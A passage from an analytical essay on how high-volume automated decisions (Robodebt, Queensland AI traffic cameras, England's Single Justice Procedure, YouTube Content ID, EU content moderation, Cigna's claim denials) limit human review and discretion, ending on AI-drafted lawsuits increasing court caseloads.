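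But the department did not have to make that trade. Reviewing the original 866,857 mismatches at an hour each would have taken about 540 officer-years. If an officer costs $100,000 a year, that is $54 million, or 5% of the savings the government expected. Reviews probably took longer, and at ten hours each they would have used about half of the savings. If the debts had been real, the government could still have afforded to check them. It could also have continued to check only the strongest cases.

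The 985 cancellations had almost nothing to do with volume. They averaged about 36 a month, and an official had already considered each person's excuse. Another half hour on each case would have taken under 500 hours over more than two years, about a third of one official's working year. The law required this extra work and the budget could easily have covered it, but nobody had told the officials that there was another question to consider.

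The low volume of cancellations may even have helped hide the mistake. Robodebt's errors were widely reported within about three months of the full launch because so many people received notices at once, although ministers defended the scheme for nearly three more years. The unlawful cancellations affected people with little money for lawyers and continued for 17 months before anyone noticed. Regular checks on a random sample of decisions (see the section on alternatives to individual review) could have caught both problems early. Checking a single cancellation file against the statute, instead of the department's guidance, would have revealed that error.

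## Automated traffic cameras and the discretion not to prosecute

Robodebt raised many of its debts without anyone checking the figures. Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras also use software to look for offences, but three people look at the evidence before a driver gets a fine. The state's auditor has published how many cases remained after each check in 2024. These figures can be used to examine what happens to the discretion not to prosecute when a machine detects the offence.

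### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and an image-recognition system flags possible phone use and front seatbelts worn incorrectly or not at all. Employees of the camera supplier check the flagged images and pass likely offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two officers review each one. The numbers below come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

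| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | |
| Assessments the supplier's staff reviewed | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Potential offences the revenue office reviewed | 137,000 | 5.1% |
| Fines | 114,000 | 83% |

About one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine. One car can account for more than one assessment, because the system can check the same photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt. The fines counted include those the office later withdrew.

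Human review is practical here because the software first filters out almost all assessments. Spending one minute on every assessment would have taken 3.47 million hours, or about 2,170 full-time employees working 1,600 hours a year. Spending one minute on each of the 2.7 million flagged assessments would take about 28 employees. With a staff of about 14, the revenue office could have two officers each spend five minutes on every potential offence.

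The supplier's reviewers rejected about 19 in 20 cases, and the revenue office rejected one in six of the rest, whereas Utah's judges eventually approved 98% of search warrants. The review therefore seems real, but the rejections don't show that the 114,000 fines were correct. Five in six of the files that reach the revenue office end in a fine, so an officer there may come to expect an offence.

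The transport department audits the system weekly by comparing its results with human assessments. These audits measure whether people and software agree, but both can misread the same blurred photograph. In February 2025 Michael Berkman, a member of the state parliament, asked for the error rates from accuracy testing and the share of fines that people contest. The minister's answer, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contains neither.

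### Choices nobody has published

An English police force publishes the speeds at which it will normally act. The closest equivalent in Queensland is the threshold at which the software flags an assessment. No person considers the possible offences that fall below it, so some drivers are spared for reasons unrelated to mercy. Brown and Raj (2026), in *Harnessing AI*, report that overseas detection systems perform poorly on light-coloured vehicles in bright sun, so a driver might escape a fine because of the car's colour.

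The next choice is in the "business rules" that reviewers use to decide what counts as an offence. Berkman asked for these too. The minister replied that the transport department "no longer holds or can share" the procedures and referred him to the Treasurer. Berkman put the question to the Treasurer in April 2025 (Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 323* (2025)). Brown and Raj, whose article appeared in May 2026, still describe the rules as unpublished.

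The rules matter most for incorrectly worn belts, which accounted for nearly 75% of Queensland's seatbelt fines in 2023. The law sets a standard, that a belt be "properly adjusted and fastened". To apply it to 137,000 files, reviewers need something more like a rule, just as the programmers in the speed-limit experiment had to pick a tolerance. Brown and Raj suspect, from examples on the department's website, that reviewers expect the belt to cross the body in a straight line at 45 degrees. A properly worn belt may not sit that way on a short, pregnant or large-breasted passenger.

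Accounts also differ on what happens when a reviewer can't tell whether there was an offence. According to a letter from the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties (*Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences*), the department says it issues no fine if glare or weather prevents the reviewer from seeing an offence clearly. Brown and Raj write that if a reviewer cannot see the belt going over the shoulder, the process treats it as being under the arm. They rely partly on hundreds of poor images posted online by drivers with a grievance, which can't show how common the problem is. Publishing the business rules would settle what reviewers are supposed to do.

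All of these choices concern whether an offence happened. In the terms of the English charging test, they belong to the evidential stage, and nobody in the chain has the information to ask whether a fine is in the public interest. James Lister, who chairs a parliamentary committee, gave an example in Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025). Constituents told him that they kept a doctor's letter in the glove box explaining why they could not wear a seatbelt. Police officers could read the letter at the roadside, and it had satisfied them for decades, in one case for 38 years. A camera can't read the letter, and the camera process required a new certified form even though the medical reason had not changed.

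### What it costs to argue

The driver's explanation therefore cannot count until after the fine arrives. A seatbelt notice offers three options: pay, name another driver, or go to court. Drivers can also request a free online review, but Brown and Raj found that only speeding notices mention it. If the review fails, a driver who wants to keep contesting the fine has to attend a magistrates court at least twice, possibly hundreds of kilometres from home.

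A driver who disputes the camera or its image may also face the cost of the supplier's engineers, who travel from Melbourne to give evidence. Brown and Raj put this at A$8,000 to A$12,000. Suppose the cost is $10,000 and the court will order a losing driver to pay it. With a fine of $1,295, going to court has the lower expected cost only if the driver's chance of losing is below about 11% (1,295 ÷ 11,295). A driver who is 80% sure of winning would do better to pay the fine, even before counting a day off work. Brown and Raj say the department cites the high share of guilty outcomes as a sign that the system is accurate. With costs like these, the share would be high even if many of the fines were wrong.

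Drivers who contest their fines sometimes win. In March 2026 a magistrate dismissed a fine against Hugo Burton, whose passenger had slipped the seatbelt under his arm during the trip (McArthur (2026), in *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny*). Some Queensland courts have accepted that a driver who took reasonable steps commits no offence, partly because constantly checking a passenger would be a dangerous distraction.

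Cases like Burton's are common because the camera can read a number plate but can't identify a passenger. Police at the roadside can fine an adult passenger directly, but a camera fine goes to the vehicle's registered operator. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Impact Analysis Statement* (2026) reports more than 78,000 camera seatbelt fines between January 2024 and February 2026, over 52,000 of them for passengers.

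A bill before the state parliament in 2026 lets drivers name a passenger aged 16 or over, who then receives the fine instead. It also removes demerit points, which can cost a driver their licence, from passenger seatbelt offences. The fine stays at $1,295, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Departmental Brief on the Transport and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* (2026). This is a sensible repair, but it improves the rule without giving anyone an officer's power to hear an excuse and let the offence go. The bill creates such a power only at the roadside, where an officer who catches somebody speeding by more than 40 km/h can delay the licence suspension for up to 48 hours so that the driver can finish the journey.

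Critics in Western Australia, where four fixed AI cameras were due to start issuing fines on 1 December 2026, call the technology "robo-debt on wheels" (6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026)). The comparison is half right, because under both schemes disputing a mistake can cost more than paying for it. But robodebt's evidence was made up by averaging people's income, while a photograph at least shows the actual car and the people in it.

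### Mistakes that a photograph can't show

New York's transport authority mounts AI cameras on buses to ticket vehicles that block bus lanes and stops. In 2024, NBC New York reported that the system had wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, hundreds of them legally parked. The mistake was discovered after drivers complained about tickets for places where the signs allowed parking. The cameras had apparently recorded the cars correctly, but the software had the wrong parking rules for some streets. City staff review the recordings before a ticket goes out, but a reviewer who sees a parked car in a clip labelled as a bus lane has little reason to doubt the label.

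Queensland had a comparable failure. In 2023 the state admitted that it had wrongly penalised 1,842 drivers, and Brown and Raj cite this figure when they question the cameras' accuracy. But the government said at the time that its systems had wrongly doubled the demerit points for a second seatbelt offence, so the photographs could all have been accurate.

In both places, as with Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, checking a few finished penalties against the street signs or the statute would have helped more than reviewing each image again.

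### Ninety seconds on paper

Prosecution in England and Wales reached a similar scale without any AI. Since 2015, the Single Justice Procedure has allowed one magistrate, with a legal adviser, to decide minor cases in private from written papers. These include speeding, driving without insurance and watching television without a licence. The defendant gets a notice by post and has 21 days to plead. If the defendant doesn't reply, the magistrate can still convict.

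The procedure handles roughly 750,000 cases a year, a large share of all criminal prosecutions in the country. A commonly quoted estimate is that a typical case takes about 90 seconds. At that pace, a year's cases take about 18,750 hours, the work of about 12 full-time magistrates.

The order in which people receive information matters more than the pace. A prosecutor is supposed to consider the public interest before bringing a case, but at that point often knows only that a car had no insurance. The explanation comes later, with the plea, and goes to the court. The *Evening Standard* found prosecutions of people with dementia and people in hospital, some of whose relatives had written to explain. A magistrate who reads such a letter can reduce the sentence or send the case to an open hearing, but the prosecutor, who could have dropped the case, may never see the letter.

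These individual cases don't show how often prosecutors would have changed their minds. But the Magistrates' Association, whose members decide the cases, thought the problem serious enough in March 2024 to ask that prosecutors read every plea and mitigation letter first. This would cost little. If a fifth of defendants wrote and each letter took five minutes to read, prosecutors would need another 12,500 hours a year, or about eight full-time staff nationwide.

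Several rail companies made a more basic error by using the procedure to prosecute fare evasion under an 1889 Act, although Parliament had never allowed it for that offence. In August 2024 the chief magistrate, Paul Goldspring, declared six test cases void, and estimates at the time put similar convictions at more than 74,000. A magistrate had dealt with each case individually, but this did not prevent the error.

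In March 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on stricter oversight of private prosecutors and of the procedure, including a binding code of practice and inspections. Inspections would be a good way to address the rail error, but fixing the problem with the letters requires changing who reads what and when.

### Did lawmakers expect most people to get away with it?

Economists since Gary Becker (1968) have described the deterrent effect of a fine in terms of its expected cost, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 400 with a 1% chance of detection has an expected cost of 4. With a 90% chance, the expected cost is 360. To keep it at 4 with 90% detection, a legislature would have to cut the fine to about 4.44.

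Critics of automated enforcement often argue that lawmakers set penalties expecting police to catch few offenders, so cameras make the law far harsher than anyone voted for. Cameras do make the law harsher. In New South Wales, the number of seatbelt fines rose by 2,357% to 132,755 in 2024–25, after camera detection began (Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026)). If people's habits stayed the same, the expected cost of a badly worn belt rose nearly 25-fold, and the state would have had to cut its A$423 fine to about A$17 to cancel the increase.

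The claim that lawmakers set fines high to compensate for rare detection is much weaker. Queensland's cameras began detecting seatbelt offences in 2021. In July 2022 the state raised the fine from $400 to $1,000, and the transport minister pointed to the huge number of people the cameras had caught (InDaily Queensland, *Seat belt fines doubled to $1000*, 2022). If the $400 fine had been set high to make up for rare detection, better detection would have been a reason to lower it. The government seems to have based the fine on how dangerous it considers the conduct, since the fine for using a phone while driving is the same.

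Demerit points fit the critics' theory better. A driver with a full Queensland licence has a limit of 12 points, and a seatbelt offence carries four, so three detections reach the limit even without the doubling for repeat offences. When police catch 1% of offences, three detections suggest around 300 offences, and the state can reasonably treat the driver as a persistent offender. At 90%, they suggest three or four. The threshold depends on inferring recklessness from being caught, which fails when nearly everyone is caught. The Queensland transport department came close to saying this in 2026, when it justified dropping points for passenger offences partly as a way to "rebalance the impacts of increased camera enforcement".

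For the average driver in Queensland, the chance of detection is still far below 90%. In 2024 the state had nine portable cameras and fixed cameras covering 12 lanes. But somebody who commutes through one of those lanes is photographed daily. A driver who habitually tucks the belt under one arm could pass the camera ten times before the first notice arrives by post and owe $12,950, even without a surcharge for repeat offences. A police officer would have stopped the car on the first day, probably preventing the other nine offences. Treating all offences before the first notice arrives as one would restore some of the protection the stop gave drivers against repeated fines.

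### The case for catching everyone

The strongest reason to accept all this is that cameras seem to save lives. In a 2010 Cochrane review of speed cameras, Cecilia Wilson and colleagues found that every study measuring crashes reported fewer near cameras. The reductions ranged from 8% to 49% for all crashes, and from 11% to 44% for those causing death or serious injury. Many of the studies were weak, and authorities tend to install cameras after an unusually bad year, after which crashes would have fallen anyway. Still, studies across several countries consistently found reductions.

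The evidence for seatbelts is weaker. The Queensland transport department calculates that people not wearing a belt are about nine times as likely to die in a crash, and 25 of them died on the state's roads in 2024. It also reports that drivers have worn belts more since the cameras were introduced, while passenger offences have stayed noticeably higher than driver offences. Drivers pay the fine and passengers usually don't, so one would expect this difference if the penalty works. However, most of the fines are for belts worn incorrectly, while the ninefold figure applies to people who wore none.

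The speed cameras in these studies generally allowed some tolerance above the limit, so the benefits came from reliable but incomplete enforcement. The studies therefore don't show that fining every offender saves more lives than fining most of them. A state could probably keep most of the safety benefit and still send a warning instead of a fine for a first, minor offence.

Cameras also remove an officer's choice of whom to stop, which is often unfair. Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used location data from Lyft drivers in Florida and found that drivers from ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed. Xu and colleagues (2024) estimated the racial makeup of drivers on each road in Chicago. Where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of camera tickets but made up about 70% of police stops. The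 discretion that lets an officer excuse a parent driving a sick child to hospital also produces this disparity in stops, and no one has found a way to keep the leniency without risking the bias.

However, ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority Black and Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. The two Chicago findings are compatible because a camera can treat everyone who passes it alike while the city puts more cameras, or wider and faster roads, in some neighbourhoods than in others. Choosing where cameras go is also a form of discretion. An unfair choice affects every driver on the road, but people can at least examine it on a map.

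## Content removal and insurance claims decided in seconds

Governments ran the benefit systems and traffic cameras described so far, but private companies make far more decisions of this kind. A music publisher that wants a video taken down and a health insurer that refuses to pay for a blood test are both supposed to apply a legal standard to one person's facts. Companies make these decisions at volumes no court has handled, and almost none of them reach a court.

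### Twenty-nine seconds of Prince

American copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as *fair use*. Judges decide whether a use qualifies by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Courts have applied this test fairly rarely. The law professor Barton Beebe found 306 reported federal opinions from 1978 to 2005 that made substantial use of the four factors.

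In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second home video of her young children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. An employee of Universal, which managed Prince's publishing rights, was searching YouTube for his songs and included the video in a takedown notice with more than 200 others. Under Universal's guidelines, the employee had to judge whether the song was a significant focus of the video. The guidelines did not mention fair use. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) requires the sender of a takedown notice to state a good faith belief that the law does not authorise the use. Lenz sued, arguing that Universal could not have formed that belief without considering fair use.

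The federal appeals court for the western states agreed with her on the law, holding that copyright owners must "consider fair use before sending a takedown notification" (quoted in Tushnet, 2015). The duty is light, because the judges said they would not overrule a sender's honest belief that a use was unfair, even if they would have reached the opposite conclusion themselves.

In the 2015 opinion, the judges also suggested that a program could make a "first cut" and leave people to review what remained, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Retcons Its Dancing Baby Fair Use Decision* (2016). They mentioned a proposal to let software send a notice only if a video's sound and pictures both matched the same work and almost the whole video came from it. That test would have protected Lenz, because the pictures were of her own kitchen. Game Developer quotes the judges as saying that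 algorithms appeared to be "a valid and good faith middle ground".

Both sides asked for a rehearing. In March 2016 the Ninth Circuit refused but issued an amended opinion, *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2016). The judges kept the duty to consider fair use but cut nearly two pages, including the passage on algorithms and a statement that the consideration "need not be searching or intensive", according to Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby*. The judges left open whether a sender may leave fair use to a program, which is the most important question for anyone sending notices in bulk.

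### Claims that are not notices

YouTube had meanwhile built Content ID, which mostly avoids the question. Copyright owners give the system copies of their works, and it compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the owner's behalf and does what the owner chose in advance, such as blocking the video or taking its advertising revenue. It makes these claims under YouTube's own arrangements with owners and uploaders, not through DMCA notices, so the duty in *Lenz* does not obviously apply.

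Content ID processed a record 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). That is about 79 a second, so the system processes as many claims in four seconds as Beebe found opinions in 28 years. Having people spend one minute on each claim would take about 26,000 full-time employees.

An uploader who objects goes through several steps:

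1. The uploader disputes the claim, for example by explaining that the video is a parody.
2. The claimant, not YouTube, reviews the dispute. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* gives the claimant 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or ask for the video's removal. If the claimant does nothing, the claim expires.
3. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant must then either give up or send a formal removal request, which can put a copyright strike on the uploader's account. Three strikes can end the account.

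Only a formal removal request clearly triggers the duty to consider fair use. By the time one is filed, the uploader has objected at least once and risks losing the account.

### What half a percent proves

Uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual ones in 2024, and they won more than 65% of disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The dispute rate depends on both how often claims are wrong and how often people object to wrong claims. YouTube publishes no figure for the second, so the low dispute rate doesn't establish that at least 99% of claims are correct.

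If the claim was wrong in every dispute the uploader won and right in every other dispute, then about 0.35% of all claims were both wrong and disputed (65% of 0.54%). The table shows what this implies for all wrong claims, including undisputed ones.

| Uploaders who dispute a wrong claim | Share of all claims that are wrong | Wrong claims in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.35% | about 8 million |
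| One in ten | 3.5% | about 77 million |
| One in fifty | about 18% | about 390 million |

All three rows fit the published figures equally well. Uploaders probably object rarely, because copyright owners chose to make money from more than 90% of claims instead of blocking the video. Someone whose holiday video earned nothing loses very little if a record company collects the advertising revenue. Even if the claim is wrong, an appeal that risks a strike would not be worth the time.

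The win rate is unreliable too. Google's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 attributes uploaders' wins to claimants who released the claim or did not respond in time. Some of those claimants presumably saw that they were wrong, but others may have decided that a claim worth a few cents was not worth defending. In the second case, the uploader wins without anyone having weighed the four factors.

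The higher dispute rate for manual claims doesn't show that people make more mistakes than software. People probably make manual claims where the software found no match, as with short or altered clips, and those are the uses most likely to be fair.

### Nearly eight billion decisions a year

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts something a user posted must issue a statement of reasons and file a copy in a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion of these statements from the 180 days to early September 2026, a rate of about 7.7 billion a year. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

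Most of these decisions have nothing to do with free speech. Google Shopping alone accounts for the large majority, nearly all of them removals of product listings, according to Maynard's independent analysis of the data, *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025, which is a better figure for disputes over what people say and share.

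There is some reason to doubt the automated share. Trujillo and colleagues found faults in all eight platforms' reporting. They also cite earlier research that found X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but did not mark the corresponding decisions as fully automated in the database. Companies and regulators discussed such inconsistencies at a meeting on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

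The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not the law on illegal content. These decisions must still meet a legal standard, because Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to apply their terms proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. This requirement covers billions of decisions a year, many of which no person sees. The law guarantees human involvement only after someone complains, when Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision and bars platforms from leaving it entirely to software.

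### From complaint to outside review

People complain about social media decisions much more often than about copyright claims. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up what the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube received about 38 million complaints, equal to 6% of the statements that the eight social platforms filed. The true share of decisions contested is lower, because users can also complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported.

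The table covers all the largest platforms, including marketplaces. It also covers the Oversight Board, the independent body Meta created to rule on a few disputed posts. The figures cover different periods, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Stage | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the EU database | 3.8 billion | 180 days to September 2026 |
| Internal complaints with a known outcome | 45.3 million | second half of 2025 |
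| Disputes sent to outside bodies | 14,989 | second half of 2025 |
| Disputes that those bodies decided | 7,770 | second half of 2025 |
| Oversight Board decisions, worldwide | 53 | 2023 |

Platforms reversed their original decision in 39% of the complaints they ruled on, or 17.7 million. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without outcomes. The totals don't show whether a rate as high as SHEIN's comes from a bad filter or from a complaints process that upholds nearly every complaint.

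Platforms also have some control over how many complaints they receive, because they may suspend people who repeatedly file unfounded ones. YouTube reported 1.5 million such suspensions in six months, compared with 7 million complaints decided. Many of the suspended accounts may well have belonged to spammers, but outsiders can't check that. A suspension also blocks any valid complaints the person would have filed later.

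Users who lose can go to one of eleven certified outside bodies, which decided against the platform in 85.5% of cases. The largest of these, Appeals Centre Europe, may side with users less readily than that figure implies. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a rate of 74% for cases in which staff could see the disputed content. They often can't see it, and in one year the centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. The centre has in the past found for users by default when a platform supplied nothing, which may explain part of the 85.5% rate.

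The centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. It initially accepted more than 19,600 as eligible and could inspect the content in nearly 5,000 decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The 86% in the title refers to reported scams that platforms had left online. The EU database doesn't record decisions to leave content up, so its billions of entries don't include such mistakes.

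Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), outside review costs users nothing, and platforms pay whether they win or lose. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) consider this a serious flaw. The idea for the system came from a laboratory game in which outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. Complainants in the game paid a fee that they got back only if they won, and the platform had to follow the result. The DSA makes the fee optional and the result non-binding. Since users choose which body hears their case, competition has driven the fee to zero.

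Sullivan and colleagues work with a partnership of platforms, which have an obvious interest in fewer disputes, but the argument is reasonable. More than half of the disputes at Appeals Centre Europe failed its first eligibility check, and a small refundable fee might have discouraged some of them. It would also discourage people with good cases about posts with no monetary value. There is only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, so too few cases still looks like a bigger problem than too many. In November the European Commission made Meta's promise to simplify its complaint systems legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). This should bring in more complaints.

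Nobody knows how often platforms follow the decisions of out-of-court dispute settlement bodies. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside researchers, lists implementation among five problem areas and concludes that the system works only if platforms cooperate.

Meta's Oversight Board received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and decided 53 cases. Meta must follow the board's ruling on each post, but the board chooses cases mainly for what they reveal about a policy. Choosing cases this way makes sense when one faulty instruction affects thousands of posts, though it does nothing for most of the people who appealed.

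### A balancing test run by a search engine

Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, people in Europe have been able to ask Google to remove pages from the results for their name. Google has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page. It might keep a page about a surgeon's old malpractice case, for example, but remove one about a private citizen's spent conviction for a minor theft.

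In *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), Theo Bertram and colleagues, most of them at Google, examined removal requests covering 3.2 million web addresses. Google had removed about 45% of the addresses. Human reviewers assessed every request, considering who was asking, what the page contained and where it came from.

Google therefore had people apply a balancing test to about 640,000 pages a year. At ten minutes a page, that takes about 67 full-time reviewers, which a company of its size can easily afford. The removal rate was close to half, which suggests that the reviewers were making real choices. The weakness is that the page's publisher normally takes no part before Google decides, and the readers who lose a search result never find out. Only a disappointed requester is likely to complain, so any outside correction will tend to push Google towards removing more.

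### 1.2 seconds for a refusal

American health insurers usually pay only for care that is medically necessary. Medical necessity is a standard, and many states require a doctor to apply it before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of the news organisation ProPublica described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, applied that standard.

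Cigna's PxDx system compared the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair was on a list of acceptable combinations, Cigna paid automatically. Otherwise, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches without opening a patient's file. ProPublica's reporters calculated from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told them it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

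Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, so his doctor ordered a vitamin D test. The test found a severe deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed repeatedly, and an independent reviewer eventually found that the test had been necessary. The computer had processed only two codes, which could not show that he was in pain, and the doctor who signed the refusal letter had apparently not checked.

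Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine tests, used simple sorting rather than AI, and resembled those of other insurers and government programmes. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so it left nobody without care. That last point matters, but a patient billed $350 for one test may decide against the next.

Requiring a person to make every refusal protects people only if refusing takes some work. On paper, Cigna's PxDx had the same safeguard as Canada's visa system: software could approve, but only a person could refuse. The number of refusals in Canada depends on how many files officers can read, while Cigna's doctors could refuse claims as fast as they could click.

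Proper reviews would have been affordable. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, that is $3.75 million, or $12.50 a claim, which is small compared with a $350 bill but nearly a third of a $40 one. An insurer that had to review claims properly might save money by paying very small ones without review.

Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal, according to an internal document that ProPublica obtained. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without anyone reading a file. Appeals are even rarer on the federal health insurance marketplace, where insurers refused 73 million in-network claims in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research group. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those refusals, and insurers changed their decision in 44% of the appeals. Most of the refusals were for reasons other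 than medical necessity, so the figures are weak evidence of how well doctors review claims.

### Courts and legislatures insist on a doctor

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that it had violated state law and the terms of its own plans. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue. Under the plans, a medical director was to decide whether care was necessary, and Drozd did not accept that a doctor's signature on an algorithm's result met that requirement. For the ruling, he assumed that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

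A UnitedHealth subsidiary used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit, patients' families allege that more than 90% of appealed coverage refusals are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The company denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the families pursue their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised decisions by clinical staff. Even if both percentages are right, only about 0.18% of refusals are known to have been wrong, though the real share could be far higher, as with Content ID.

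Several state legislatures have responded with laws on physician review:

- **California**, since January 2025, requires a licensed professional to make any refusal based on medical necessity. If an insurer uses software, the software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances.
- **Texas**, since September 2025, forbids automated systems to make such refusals, even in part.
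- **Arizona**, since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement.

California's requirement to consider a patient's medical history addresses the fault in PxDx most directly, because a system that only compares two codes can't meet it. A ban on denials by AI alone would achieve less, because Cigna said it didn't use AI and a doctor had signed every denial.

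These laws also leave out many patients. Around two-thirds of American workers with insurance through their job are in plans that their employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Federal regulations require these plans to consult a health professional about refusals on medical grounds, but only when the patient appeals. The DSA likewise guarantees human involvement only to people who complain.

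### The same duty, different missing facts

In both copyright and health insurance, lawmakers or judges required someone to consider each case individually, but the number of cases determined how much thought each one got. Copyright owners moved most of their claims into a system where this duty hardly applies. Cigna kept doctors in the process, but only to sign the decisions. *Automation bias* doesn't explain either outcome well, since a person has to look at a machine's result before trusting it too much.

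Better decisions would require different things in the two fields. To judge whether a parody is fair, a reviewer mostly needs the video and the original, and YouTube's computers already have both. A language model could at least pick out videos with commentary or a joke and send them to a person before a claim takes effect. The judges in *Lenz* deleted a similar idea from their opinion. The model would be much worse at judging the effect on the market, because the video contains little evidence of it.

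An insurer with only two codes doesn't have the facts. No program can find van Terheyden's bone pain in a billing code, so somebody has to request his doctor's notes. That takes time on both sides, and the insurer saves money when nobody does it. Copyright owners have a similar incentive not to check, since a wrong claim earns them advertising revenue until someone objects.

Proposals to judge platforms by how their whole system performs, instead of case by case, would suit the copyright problem better than the medical one, because a patient with a wrong bill needs that bill corrected. A smaller change that would help is requiring insurers to record which documents the doctor opened and for how long. The new state laws set no minimum review time, and doctors could easily meet a fixed minimum by leaving a file open. Cigna's records were detailed enough for reporters to calculate the 1.2-second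 review time, so a regulator could ask for the same data without waiting for a leak.

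## AI-written claims and complaints reaching human tribunals

Insurers, platforms and benefit agencies have depended on most people not objecting to their decisions. Writing an appeal used to take several evenings or a lawyer, and many people with good cases never started. AI chatbots now do much of that work. People still decide the cases in the courts and tribunals described below, but they are receiving more claims, and often longer ones.

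### What it costs to write a claim

Suppose two British workers are deciding whether to bring claims against their former employers. Asha has a 90% chance of recovering £500 in unpaid wages, and Ben has a 5% chance of winning £9,000 for discrimination, so each claim is worth £450 on average. If preparing a claim takes 40 hours and they value their time at £15 an hour, the work costs each of them £600 and neither files. If a chatbot cuts the work to ten hours, it costs £150 and both file.

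The effort kept out Asha's strong claim as well as Ben's weak one. Fees seem to work similarly. Britain charged for employment tribunal claims from 2013 to 2017, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. When the Supreme Court struck down the fees, it noted that the share of claims that succeeded had, if anything, fallen too.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses a more general version of this model, in which people can do nothing, pay a lawyer or do the legal work themselves. AI makes the last option easier, so it attracts both people who would never have sued and people who would have hired a lawyer, but only the first group adds to the number of cases.

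Chatbots also make each case slower to decide, because longer documents take longer to read. In the formula N × c ≤ R, they therefore lower the review capacity R as well as raising the contest rate c. A chatbot can produce 5,000 words in a minute or two, while a judge who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes to read them. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports that Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, argued in September that having to pay a lawyer used to limit long submissions.

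### More people are suing without a lawyer

The best data come from the US federal courts. For about two decades, roughly 11% of non-prisoner civil cases there involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that these cases averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490, or 16.8% of the total, in the 2025 fiscal year. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not decline, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

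Several details fit the theory that AI caused much of this:

- **Plaintiffs, not defendants.** Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. If lawyers had simply become less affordable, more defendants should have gone without one too.
- **Simple cases.** The growth came in types of case where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit. Patent and securities cases barely changed.
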